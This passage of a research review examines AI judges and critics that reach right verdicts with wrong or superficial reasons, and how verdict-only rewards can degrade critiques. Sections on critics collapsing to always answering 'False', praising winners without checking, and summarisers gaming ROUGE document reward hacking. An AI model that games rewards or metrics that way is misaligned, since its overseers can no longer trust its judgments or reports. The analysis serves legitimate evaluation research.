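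OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. The reasons o3 gave matched every point except the one about hashtags, for a score of 3 out of 4. The reasons o3-mini gave were that B labels its slogans as under 100 characters, uses emojis and clearly separates its options. None of these matched, so it scored 0 out of 4.

The human checklist is also open to dispute. Three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters only if hashtags count. The request was also unclear about whether the limit applied to characters or words, and the four slogans together have about 65 words.

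Among the 19 models the team tested, those with more accurate verdicts generally had higher rationale consistency, but o3-mini was a clear exception in all four subject areas. Its verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro's verdict accuracy but had substantially lower consistency. Even the best models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

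That figure is an average of how many human points the judge recovered, including in comparisons where it chose the wrong answer. It doesn't measure how many of the judge's own reasons were true. It therefore doesn't mean that 60% of right verdicts had wrong reasons. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is more informative, since their verdicts were similarly accurate and the same procedure was used to grade both.

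Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training as a strategy for pursuing different goals later. Nothing in the audit suggests that o3-mini had such a strategy. It may have compared the slogans' formatting because that took less work than counting characters.

### How often a right verdict has a poor critique

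Wang, Wang and colleagues measured the problem more directly in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, also on HelpSteer3. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with the human one. The critique was unsound in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge in the RM-R1 family.

The team found hardly any such mismatches in mathematics, but part of that difference may come from the grading. Gemini used a reference solution to grade whether the math reasoning was valid, whereas it graded critiques on whether their reasons resembled those of a particular group of people. A sound critique that stressed a different fault could fail this second test.

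Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, audited more judges and used three datasets. They define the rate of spurious correctness as

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{right verdicts whose critique fails the check}}{\text{all right verdicts}}$$

Gemini 3 Pro runs the check by extracting the decisive reasons for the preference from a reference critique and determining whether the judge identified them. The judge's critique also fails if it invents a fault or is too vague. In the paper's example of the problem, someone writes about freezing during a presentation, and the judge rightly prefers the warmer of two replies, but only because that reply has a bulleted list.

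The table gives the results for twelve of the judges, in percent. "Thinking" versions reason at length before they answer.

| Judge | Right verdicts, HelpSteer3 | S-Corr, HelpSteer3 | S-Corr, RewardBench 2 | S-Corr, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 12.4 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
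| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 | 15.7 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 chat | 77.5 | 20.5 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 chat | 75.9 | 24.9 | 13.9 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 16.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| RM-R1-DS-32B | 73.2 | 50.7 | 25.0 | 46.5 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |

On HelpSteer3, accuracy varies by less than seven points across these judges, while spurious correctness varies by more than fifty. RRM-32B, a specialised judge, gives slightly more accurate verdicts than the general-purpose Qwen3-14B. But only 31% of its judgments combine a right verdict with a critique that passed, compared with 45% for Qwen3-14B.

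Lai and colleagues conclude that more capable models, and models that reason at length, have less spurious correctness. This holds for most of their comparisons, but the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than the non-thinking version on all three datasets. GPT-OSS-120B, with 120 billion parameters, also had a higher rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 (37.9%) than a Qwen3 thinking model with 4 billion (34.9%). The two specialised judges are at the bottom of the table, but the models differ in other ways too, so it would take a before-and-after comparison to establish whether training a model to judge makes its critiques worse.

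The newest models in these audits, including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, came out in late 2025, so the rates are about a year old and may not apply to the judges developers use now.

### One critique, three results

The three 2026 audits can give different results for the same critique. Suppose annotators preferred a correct program to the earlier one whose loop leaves out n. They objected that the faulty program omits n, has no comments, doesn't check for negative inputs and has no example. A judge picks the correct program and gives three true reasons: the other one omits n, is slower than the formula n(n + 1)/2, and doesn't declare its input's type.

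The judge recovered one of the four human points, so its rationale consistency is 25%. The critique would probably pass the R-Align audit, because it identifies the decisive fault and contains no invented claims.

The method used by Wang, Wang and colleagues could fail this critique. They count "key arguments", meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, only that error counts on the human side, while all of the judge's key arguments still count. If the grader treats all three of the judge's reasons as key arguments, recall is 1 and precision is 1/3, so F1 is 0.5. The paper's training reward requires an F1 above 0.5, so the critique would fail if the audit used the same threshold. With one fewer extra reason, F1 would be 0.67 and the critique would pass.

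This difference in scoring may partly explain why Wang, Wang and colleagues found unsound critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts on HelpSteer3, while Lai and colleagues found them behind 12%. Extra reasons lower an F1 score, but in R-Align they count against a critique only if they are false or contradict the reference. In their prompt for judges, Wang, Wang and colleagues also request only a brief summary of the reasons, so a judge might leave out a fault it had identified while thinking.

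The two papers also used different references and graders. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared critiques with the annotators' own comments and used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro combine the annotators' comments into one critique and then grade critiques against it. The judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 82.1% in one paper and 78.4% in the other, so the prompts or the test examples can't have been identical.

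The published results don't show how much each difference contributed. To find out, researchers could apply both scoring methods to one set of critiques. Among critiques with the right verdict, the share that miss the decisive fault entirely is probably closer to 12%. The 26% may also include critiques that mention the fault among several other reasons.

### How well the graders match reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested their method on 49 examples from HelpSteer3, after labelling by hand whether each critique correctly identified the problems. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the critiques' key arguments with those in human critiques, it agreed with 45 of the 49 labels (92%). Without the human critiques, it agreed with only 36. That supports using a reference, but with so few examples, the true rate of agreement when using one could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. If all the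 errors went in the same direction, an 8% error rate could move the 26% figure to 18% or 34%, but could not account for the whole problem.

Lai and colleagues ran a similar check on 53 right verdicts by Qwen3-14B. People decided whether each critique was consistent with the reference critique, and Gemini 3 Pro's decisions had an F1 score of 0.90 against theirs. This check covered only one judge, and Gemini had written the reference critiques. The check therefore supports Gemini's matching on HelpSteer3 but doesn't test whether the references were right or complete.

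Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced their grader, Qwen3 Plus, with DeepSeek-R1 and got almost the same scores (R² = 0.98). The models also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing comparisons that other annotators had labelled (rank correlation 0.85). In R-Align, by contrast, the best alternative grader, GPT-OSS-120B, reached an F1 of only 0.84 against Gemini 3 Pro's decisions on HelpSteer3.

These results needn't conflict, because Wang, Liu and colleagues compared averages over many critiques, in which individual disagreements can cancel out, while Lai and colleagues compared decisions on single critiques. Such graders may be good enough to rank models even if they often misjudge individual critiques.

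### When the judge also wrote the reference

Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on all three datasets in R-Align, but it had also written the reference critiques and decided which critiques matched them. A model is likely to stress the same faults when it judges as when it writes a reference, so Gemini's low rate is weak evidence that it diagnoses well.

The problem is more serious for RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, which provide a preferred answer but no human explanation of the choice. Lai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro which answer was better and asked it to explain why. If it found no important difference, they instructed it to justify the label with minor factors such as tone or brevity.

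As a judge, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with only 62.7% of the labels in PPE-Preference, so for more than a third of the pairs it had to justify an answer it had not chosen. Those pairs can't raise its own rate of spurious correctness, which covers only right verdicts. But another judge that chose the labelled answer for a good reason would be counted as spuriously correct if Gemini had written a different reason.

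This bias doesn't explain the whole ranking. GPT-5 thinking, which comes from a different company, did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three datasets. On HelpSteer3, where human comments constrained the references, the rates still ranged from 12% for GPT-5 thinking to 59% for RRM-32B. Favouritism towards Gemini can't explain that gap, although a shared style among the strongest models might contribute to it.

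### Valid reasons that the reference leaves out

All three 2026 audits can penalise a critique for making a good point that isn't in the reference. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it mostly theoretical, because strong models from different companies had low rates of spurious correctness. If many preferences had several equally good explanations, GPT-5 thinking should have missed Gemini's explanation more often than 12% of the time.

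That argument is reasonable for the decisive reasons in HelpSteer3, but it applies less well to weaker judges, which may give shorter critiques that mention a valid secondary fault and miss the main one. Such a critique is incomplete but not as bad as one that describes a nonexistent fault, yet a pass-or-fail check scores them the same.

Rationale consistency is more exposed to the problem because it counts every point on the checklist. In an example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, a user insisted that a minister called Geoffrey Hurd had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The worse answer speculated that a different minister, Geoffrey Howe, might have called himself "mesmerized". The checklist had three points, drawn from the comments of three annotators: the quotation had no source, the answer didn't reject the user's claim, and its discussion of metaphor was irrelevant.

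The third annotator's comment, as the paper quotes it, mentions only the missing source. On this checklist that annotator would score 1 out of 3 (0.33), below the best models' average of 0.4. GPT-5 had discarded another remark, that Hurd's first name was really Douglas, as extraneous, so it wasn't on the checklist. When GPT-5 was later tested as a judge, it made a similar point about Douglas Hurd and got no credit for it. It still scored 100% because it also matched the three official points, and rationale consistency doesn't penalise extra reasons.

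The list length can also lower the score, because a judge limited to five reasons can't score above 71% on a checklist of seven points, even if all five match. The grader was also instructed to favour low scores.

A human baseline would make the best models' score of about 0.4 easier to interpret. Researchers could build each checklist from two of the annotators and score the third against it. If people also averaged about 0.4, the best models would agree with annotators about as well as annotators agree with one another. A human average of 0.8 would mean even the best models miss much of what people notice. Either way, o3-mini recovers far fewer of the human reasons than o3, though their verdicts are equally accurate.

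## Training experiments: what verdict-only rewards do to critiques

Testing whether training makes critiques worse requires grading critiques from the same model before and after training. Two of the experiments below did this on preference data. Others compare two trained critics without grading the untrained model, so they can show that a verdict-only reward produced worse critiques than an alternative, but not that the critiques were worse than before training. Still others describe critiques that were already poor when training began.

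### Two critics trained alike except for the reward

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on comparisons from HelpSteer3. They used GRPO with eight outputs per comparison, and each output had to list its reasons in order of importance before giving a verdict. They rewarded one copy only for its verdict. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for how well the listed reasons matched the human ones.

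The two copies earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts throughout training, so a developer who watched only those rewards couldn't have told them apart. But the verdict-only copy's score for reasons fell steadily and ended about 24% below the other's. The two copies agreed with the reference verdicts equally well only on the training data. On two outside benchmarks, the verdict-only critics were less accurate.

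The team also measured rationale consistency, the share of the annotators' points that a critic recovers, before and after training:

| Critic | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdict-only reward | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

The verdict-only critic lost 16% of its score on HelpSteer3 and 30% on creative writing, which was not part of its training. The HelpSteer3 loss is modest in absolute terms, since the critic went from recovering about 1.1 of the 4.4 points on an average checklist to about 0.9. Before training, it already missed three quarters of what the annotators noticed, which accounts for most of its final deficit.

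The paper gives no error bars for these scores. If scores on individual comparisons have a standard deviation of about 0.3, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.013 on the 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons and 0.03 on the 207 creative-writing ones. The falls of 0.040 and 0.071 are then unlikely to come from the choice of test items, but a second training run might still have given a different result. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained models with 14 and 30 billion parameters but report only one set of before-and-after scores and don't say which model it belongs to.

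### From evidence to praise

The same team sorted the critics' reasons into three groups. Evidence-grounded reasons cite something in the answers that a reader can check, such as the exact place of an error. Criterion-grounded reasons name a standard without locating the problem, as in "the code has a logical error". Generic or stylistic reasons could apply to almost any pair of answers, as in "Response B is more detailed". Before training, most of the model's reasons cited evidence. Verdict-only training shifted its reasons towards the other two groups, while rewarding the reasons raised the evidence-grounded share to 98.7%.

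This classification measures how specific a reason is, not whether it is true. Of the three critiques of the off-by-one program at the start, the one about the loop cites evidence, and "the logic is flawed" only invokes a criterion. But the false complaint about the variable name s could also count as evidence-grounded, because it points to something specific in the code.

DeepSeek-R1 checked every listed reason for seven types of flaw. The illustrative examples in this table compare the off-by-one program (A) with a repaired copy (B).

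| Tag | Flaw | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Concerns only format, length or tone | "B has tidier spacing." |
| F2 | Claims correctness without evidence | "B is more correct." |
| F3 | Claims relevance without pointing to content | "B fits the request better." |
| F4 | Praises one answer without comparing it to the other | "B adds every number up to n." |
| F5 | Can't be checked against the answers | "B shows more feeling for code." |
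| F6 | Draws a conclusion that doesn't follow | "B uses a loop, so its total is right." |
| F7 | Conflicts with another stated reason | "A's total is right", after "A leaves out n" |

One-sided praise (F4) rose the most under the verdict-only reward, from 17.8% of reasons to 62.0%. Uncheckable claims and comments on style alone also became more common. In the critic with a reward for reasons, one-sided praise fell to 0.05%.

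Wang, Liu and colleagues suspect that the verdict-only critic often picks a winner first and then praises it, and no longer does the work of checking. That is plausible, but they graded only the list of reasons. A critic might still compare the answers carefully before writing the list, then put little into it because the reward doesn't depend on it.

The rise in praise probably also explains part of the fall in rationale consistency. GPT-5 built the human checklists under instructions to keep only problems and errors, so a reason that praises the winner will seldom match a checklist point, even if it is true. The rise in praise and the fall in consistency are therefore not independent signs of decline. Praise is still less useful to anyone who wants to repair program A, because "B adds every number up to n" leaves the reader to work out what A did wrong.

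### A second experiment finds a decline in one model out of two

Lai and colleagues trained verdict-only critics as baselines for R-Align. They started from Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and trained them on a mixture of general, code, mathematics and HelpSteer3 comparisons, using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. The table gives percentages before and after training. The last column is the share of all comparisons in which the critic gave the right verdict and its critique passed the check.

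| Critic and test | Right verdicts | Spurious correctness | Right verdict, sound critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 | 39.5 → 40.4 |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 62.4 → 66.1 |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 34.1 → 33.5 |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 | 44.5 → 40.1 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 70.2 → 62.5 |
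| 14B, PPE-Preference | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 | 41.1 → 35.6 |

The 14B critic clearly got worse at critiquing. On all three tests, its verdicts improved slightly but its rate of spurious correctness rose by 7 to 9 points. It also produced fewer sound critiques in total, so extra lucky verdicts alone don't explain the higher rate.

Lai and colleagues conclude that optimising for verdicts alone encourages superficial heuristics, but the 8B critic's results give that conclusion little support. The critic hardly changed on HelpSteer3. On RewardBench 2, its spurious correctness rose by 1.3 points, but its accuracy rose by 6.5 points, and 3.7 of those came with sound critiques, so its diagnosis improved. The paper singles out PPE-Preference as a case where the 8B critic's verdicts improved while its reasoning got worse, but the share of sound judgments there fell by only 0.6 points.

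The difference between the two sizes could be due to chance, since the paper reports one result for each. It could also be that the 14B model started out better at diagnosis and so had more room to get worse. Before training, its spurious correctness was 5 to 8 points lower than the smaller model's. Afterwards, the two were within about 3 points of each other on every test, and the 14B critic was worse on two. Verdict-only training may move critics towards a level of diagnosis that depends on the data and the available shortcuts, wherever they start. A critic that starts below that level would then improve.

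If so, this kind of training would harm the strongest critics' critiques most. Two models are far too few to establish that, and one of the audited judges is some evidence against it. RM-R1-Qwen-32B, a specialised judge whose developers trained it with rewards for correct verdicts, had a spurious correctness of 32.9% on HelpSteer3, compared with 40.0% for the untrained 14B model. However, the 32B model's rate before its own training was not measured.

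Together, the two experiments make it likely that verdict-only training can damage critiques, but they don't show that it generally does. They are also less independent than they look, because both started from Qwen3 models, used HelpSteer3, and relied on AI models to grade the critiques. Lai and colleagues checked their grader against people, but only on critiques that Qwen3-14B wrote before training. If the grader is harsher on the style a critic picks up in training, that could explain some of the measured decline.

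### Mathematics gives a different answer

Developers can also select for agreement without a reward. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example texts. To train a critic this way, developers often have a stronger model write critiques and keep those with the right verdict. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two 14-billion-parameter models on about 10,000 such critiques of mathematical solutions. For problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, they then had the original model revise any solution that the critic called incorrect.

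Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-14B's verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the share of correct answers after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Without any critique, that share was 14.4%. Many correct verdicts were based on superficial or flawed reasoning, and the feedback often restated the problem or gave vague advice. The critiques did not become more useful, but there is no evidence here that they got worse.

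The jump in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The solver got 14.4% of the problems right, so if the team tested critics on the solver's solutions without balancing correct and incorrect ones, a critic that called every solution incorrect would have scored 85.6%. The second model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, is a better test because it solved about half the problems. Fine-tuning raised its verdict accuracy from 71.5% to 78.9%, but its score after revision went from 52.1% to 51.4%. The paper's main results list these revision scores as 50.0% and 51.3%, so a change of this size means little.

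Tang and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned critics with reinforcement learning, using only the correctness of the verdict as the reward for the first 600 steps. This time the scores after revision improved:

| Critic and test | Fine-tuned | After verdict-only reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2025 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2024 | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, OlympiadBench | 46.6 | 51.4 |
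| R1-distilled 14B, AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 55.1 |
| R1-distilled 14B, AIME 2024 | 71.4 | 73.5 |
| R1-distilled 14B, OlympiadBench | 78.7 | 80.4 |

After more training with the same reward, the Qwen2.5 critic reached 19.6% on AIME 2025. These results are the best evidence that verdict-only rewards don't always make critiques less useful.

Better verdicts could account for part of these gains, or conceivably all of them, so the gains don't prove that the critiques improved. The solver revises a solution only if the critic rejects it. A critic with perfect verdicts and blank critiques would therefore also raise the score, because the solver would keep every right solution and try again on every wrong one. On code and science questions, the same training changed the scores by at most 1.3 points.

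Some results suggest that diagnosis improved. The Qwen2.5 critic's outputs grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during reinforcement learning, so it doesn't seem to have been abandoning laborious checks. On a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, it scored 68.0, up from the original model's 49.7. But both results are for the finished critic, which had also been rewarded for successful revisions.

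Mathematics may suit verdict-only training better. A critic can check a solution by doing the calculation, but it can't calculate which of two consoling messages is kinder, so an attempt at real diagnosis has a better chance of beating the shortcut in mathematics. The data also helped. Tang and colleagues kept at most one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, so, as with the matched pairs of programs suggested earlier, a critic gains little from learning which problems are hard.

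### Critiques that were poor before training

Some of the flaws that look like damage from training are already present in the starting models. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen et al., 2025) found that existing critics tend to repeat a solution's reasoning and approve it. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo et al., 2025) started from Qwen2.5-Math models that could barely write a critique and sometimes repeated their instructions or copied out the solution they were supposed to assess.

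Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore gave another model the correct solutions, had it write example critiques, and kept only those with the right verdict. Human checkers found 6 inaccurate critiques in one sample of 30 and 7 in another. Filtering by verdict thus let a fair number of bad critiques into the training data, even though the model had been given the correct solutions.

Yang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter critic on longer critiques that re-examine each step, then trained it with reinforcement learning on solutions whose first wrong step was labelled. The wrong step is harder to guess than "correct" or "incorrect", but naming it doesn't guarantee a sound reason, as the paper's showcase example illustrates.

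The problem in that example is to find the smallest sum of four consecutive positive even integers that is a perfect square. In the solution, the integers are x, x + 2, x + 4 and x + 6, and their sum is y². The second step states that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. An untrained critic approves this step. The trained critic rejects it, in line with the reference, and gives the reason that y only has to be even.

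The trained critic's objection is mistaken because it does not account for x being even. Writing y = 2k gives x = k² − 3. Since x is even, k must be odd, so 2k − 2 and 2k + 2 are both multiples of 4. In the smallest case, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, y is 6 and the two numbers are 4 and 8. The solution could be faulted for not explaining this step, but the critic rejected a true claim, so the example meant to show deliberate criticism is a case of spurious correctness.

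### Fewer words for faults

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) compares the language of two critics trained identically except for the reward. On HelpSteer3, the critic rewarded only for its verdicts used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, while the critic also rewarded for resembling human critiques used 4,436. Words such as "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated" were more typical of the second critic, while the verdict-only critic favoured "provides", "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful".

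This fits the rise in one-sided praise, but the comparison has no baseline from before training. The verdict-only reward may have narrowed one critic's vocabulary, or the human critiques may have widened the other's. Some widening is likely, because a critic rewarded for making the same points as people may also pick up their words. A count of distinct words also depends on how much each critic writes. The word lists are also more mixed than the paper's summary of them, with "lacks" and "specific" among the words typical of the verdict-only critic, and "highlights" and "demonstrates" among those typical of the other.

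A second test in the paper measured more directly how useful the critiques are. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new answers guided only by each critic's critiques. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, 82.3% of the new answers were correct with critiques from the verdict-only critic and 87.2% with the other critic's, a difference of eight problems. The gaps were smaller on mathematics (67.0% against 68.4%) and on general requests (6.6% against 7.0%). Verdict-only training produced somewhat less useful critiques than the alternative. The team didn't run this test with the untrained critic, so it is unknown whether they were also less useful than the original model's.

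### When one verdict pays best

The crudest shortcut is to give the same verdict every time. In one of Yang, Guo and colleagues' training sets, about 75% of the solutions were wrong, and under a verdict-only reward their critic soon drifted towards answering "False" to everything.

The reward favored this policy because always answering "False" earns 0.75 on average with such data, while a critic that correctly judges 70% of right solutions and 70% of wrong ones earns only 0.70. The collapse is also hard to reverse, because if all sixteen sampled critiques of a correct solution end in "False", GRPO has no better output in the group to reinforce.

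The team fixed the problem by sampling right and wrong solutions equally often. A critic that always gives the same verdict then earns 0.5, while the imperfect but honest critic still earns 0.70. With balanced data, both the reward and the F1 score rose gradually during training.

This experiment measured only verdicts, so it doesn't establish that the critic's reasons got worse. But a critic that rejects every solution also rejects the quarter that are correct, and any reason it gives for rejecting those must be invented or irrelevant. Balancing correct and incorrect solutions removes the advantage of always giving the same verdict, but the critic can still rely on other surface cues.

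### Larger models and later work

The critics in these experiments are small by 2026 standards, with at most about 30 billion parameters, and nearly all descend from Alibaba's Qwen models. Work from late 2026 has not changed this much. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for *RightDiff*, which describes a "rationale drift" in which critics learn that length or formatting predicts the label and then make up criteria to justify their choice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, included a model from another family, Google's Gemma3-12B. Critics rewarded for both their verdicts and the content of their critiques gave more accurate verdicts on seven benchmarks than critics rewarded for verdicts alone, but verdict accuracy does not measure how verdict-only rewards changed the critiques.

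No study yet seems to have compared a frontier-size critic's critiques before and after verdict-only training, using several training runs and human graders. The result is hard to predict, because a stronger critic may be better both at diagnosis and at finding shortcuts to the right verdict.

Some indirect evidence comes from using critics to train other models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which used a stronger judge as the standard, found that critics that reason before judging were effective only if they had access to that judge's reasoning during their own training. This suggests that training on verdicts alone fails to teach critics something useful.

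*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that partly trained reasoning critics can train a creative-writing model better than fully trained ones can. This could be because the critics' reasoning gets worse late in training, or because they increasingly prefer some feature of the writing that has little to do with quality.

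## Word overlap with a reference critique: evidence from code review and peer review

A developer who worries that verdict-only rewards don't assess the critique could score the critique by comparing it with one a person wrote, so that the critic's reasons at least affect its score. But as the off-by-one example showed, a wrong critique can share most of its words with the reference, while a correct one can share almost none. Most of the evidence on this comes from code review and scientific peer review, which both have large public archives of human critiques.

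### One comment for several faults

A code change can have several faults, but a short review comment usually mentions only one. *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a programmer added a check that converts an identifier to text and compares it with a string of zeros. The human reviewer wondered whether the conversion would slow the program down. A model commented instead that an all-zero identifier would be rare, and that it might be better to check for a missing one. Naik and colleagues consider both comments valid, but the model's had a BLEU score of only 0.0458.

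Besides scoring individual comments unfairly, a reward for similarity favours critics that predict what reviewers usually say. Suppose every code change has four real faults, one of which is a vague variable name. Reviewers mention the name 40% of the time and each of the other faults 20% of the time. A critic that studies the code and reports one of the four faults at random will match the reviewer 25% of the time. A critic that always reports the name will match 40% of the time without reading the code.

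### A high score for a question mark

Word overlap can be low even when two comments identify the same fault. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer who wrote "We don't need super here" about an unneeded call to a function named `super`. A model wrote "Unnecessary call to super". Human graders gave the model's comment 4 out of 5, the highest grade for a comment that isn't an exact copy, but its BLEU score was only 17.53 out of 100.

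In another case the reviewer's whole comment was "swallow?", an objection that the code swallowed an error, meaning it caught the error and then silently ignored it. A tool that reuses comments from similar past code produced the unrelated comment "stringbuilder?". The graders gave it 1 out of 5, but its BLEU score was 70.71.

That score comes from the shared question mark. BLEU is normally zero when no word pairs match. A common fix is to add one to both the number of matches and the total for each sequence length above one word. Here one of the two tokens matches, which gives 1/2. The only word pair doesn't match, so 0/1 becomes 1/2. There are no sequences of three or four tokens, so 0/0 becomes 1/1 for each. The score is the fourth root of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 × 1, which is 0.7071. The same rule, with a penalty for shortness, reproduces the 17.53 for the useful comment about `super`.

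### How well similarity tracks human ratings

Very short comments are an extreme case, so how similarity measures do on average matters more. Jiang and colleagues took every thirteenth comment from a standard test set, for a total of 1,291, and collected the comments that four automated tools had written about the same code. Three of the researchers graded these 5,164 automated comments from 1 (unrelated to the reference) to 5 (identical). They assumed the reference was right and didn't assess the code, so a comment about a different real fault would get a 1.

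Naik and colleagues used a standard closer to diagnostic quality. They collected comments from nine systems on 300 code changes in Python, Java and JavaScript, and two of the researchers rated each comment's relevance from 1 to 5. The raters used a list of points that a review of the change might raise. A language model drafted the list, code-analysis tools added problems they detected, and the raters then deleted false claims and added missing ones. A comment could therefore rate well without resembling the human reviewer's comment.

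The table shows rank correlations with the human ratings. A value of 1 means a measure ranks the comments in the same order as people do, and 0 means no relationship. Embedding similarity uses a model that turns text into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

| Measure | Likeness to the reference (Jiang and colleagues) | Relevance to the code change (Naik and colleagues) |
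|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Embedding similarity to the reference | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, comparing with the reference | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| CRScore, which uses no human reference | – | 0.54 |

BLEU thus only weakly indicates whether a comment resembles the reference, and it doesn't indicate whether the comment is relevant. Averaging over many comments doesn't help either. When Naik and colleagues ranked the nine systems by average BLEU, the correlation with the human ranking was −0.30, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few systems.

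The figures in the first column look worse than they are, because about 91% of the comments got the lowest grade and a rank correlation treats all of these as tied. A measure that gave every comment a different score could reach only about 0.50, even if it never ranked a worse comment above a better one. Compared with that maximum, 0.38 for embeddings is fairly good and 0.22 for BLEU is still poor. GPT-4o gave whole-number grades, as the human graders did, so this maximum doesn't apply to it, and some of its lead may come from the coarser scale. Jiang and colleagues also report that its grades matched the human ones in 80% of cases, but a grader that always gave the lowest grade would have matched in about 91%.

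Embeddings did much worse on relevance than on likeness. They can match paraphrases, but they can't credit a valid point that the reference leaves out. They can also score a wrong comment highly if it is written in the reference's style. Naik and colleagues note this weakness in earlier research on BERTScore, the embedding measure in the second column.

CRScore compares a comment with a generated list of claims and problems instead of a single reference. A sentence in the comment counts as on topic if its embedding is close enough to that of any item on the list. The relevance score is an F1 score, where precision is the share of sentences on topic and recall is the share of list items covered. The correlation of 0.54 probably overstates how well this method works, because the raters worked from a corrected version of the list that CRScore used. Its matching is also imprecise. At the chosen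 threshold, a person had also marked only 52% of the matches it found between comments and list items.

Using CRScore as a reward without further checks would be risky because it tends to overrate comments that contain snippets of code. Such comments made up 45% of those it greatly overrated, but 28% of all comments. A critic could probably raise its score by quoting the program under review.

GPT-4o used the same references as BLEU and had the highest correlation with relevance, which suggests that much of BLEU's failure comes from the way it compares texts. But the references are also a problem. Naik and colleagues' raters gave the human comments an average relevance of 2.13 out of 5, while comments from GPT-3.5, already an old model by 2024, averaged 2.90. A critic that reproduced every human comment word for word would have a perfect BLEU score and be less relevant than GPT-3.5. Relevance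 favours comments that cover more of the list, as recall did in the audits by Sun and colleagues, but GPT-3.5 also scored higher than the human comments on conciseness.

### A summariser trained on ROUGE

These correlations describe comments that no one had optimised for similarity, so they don't reveal what would happen if someone did.

The best-known experiment on this, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017), compared three ways of training the same news summarisation model. The first version only learned to predict the next word of human-written summaries. The second started from the first and was then rewarded for ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. At each training step, it wrote one summary by sampling and another by always choosing the most likely next word,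 and training made the sampled summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L. The third combined this reward with next-word prediction.

For 100 articles, five people then rated each summary from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
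| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the highest overlap and the worst human ratings. One article reported that the racing driver Jenson Button had missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix because his car failed. The reward-trained model's summary opened with two good sentences, taken almost word for word from the article. It then appeared to say that Button had finished ahead of Nico Rosberg in that race, and broke up into fragments, ending with "In. . . And. ." This summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the word-prediction model's summary, which also contained a factual error, an invented visit by Button to Azerbaijan, but whose sentences were mostly intact.

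Paulus and colleagues also tried a reward based on matching word pairs. The resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

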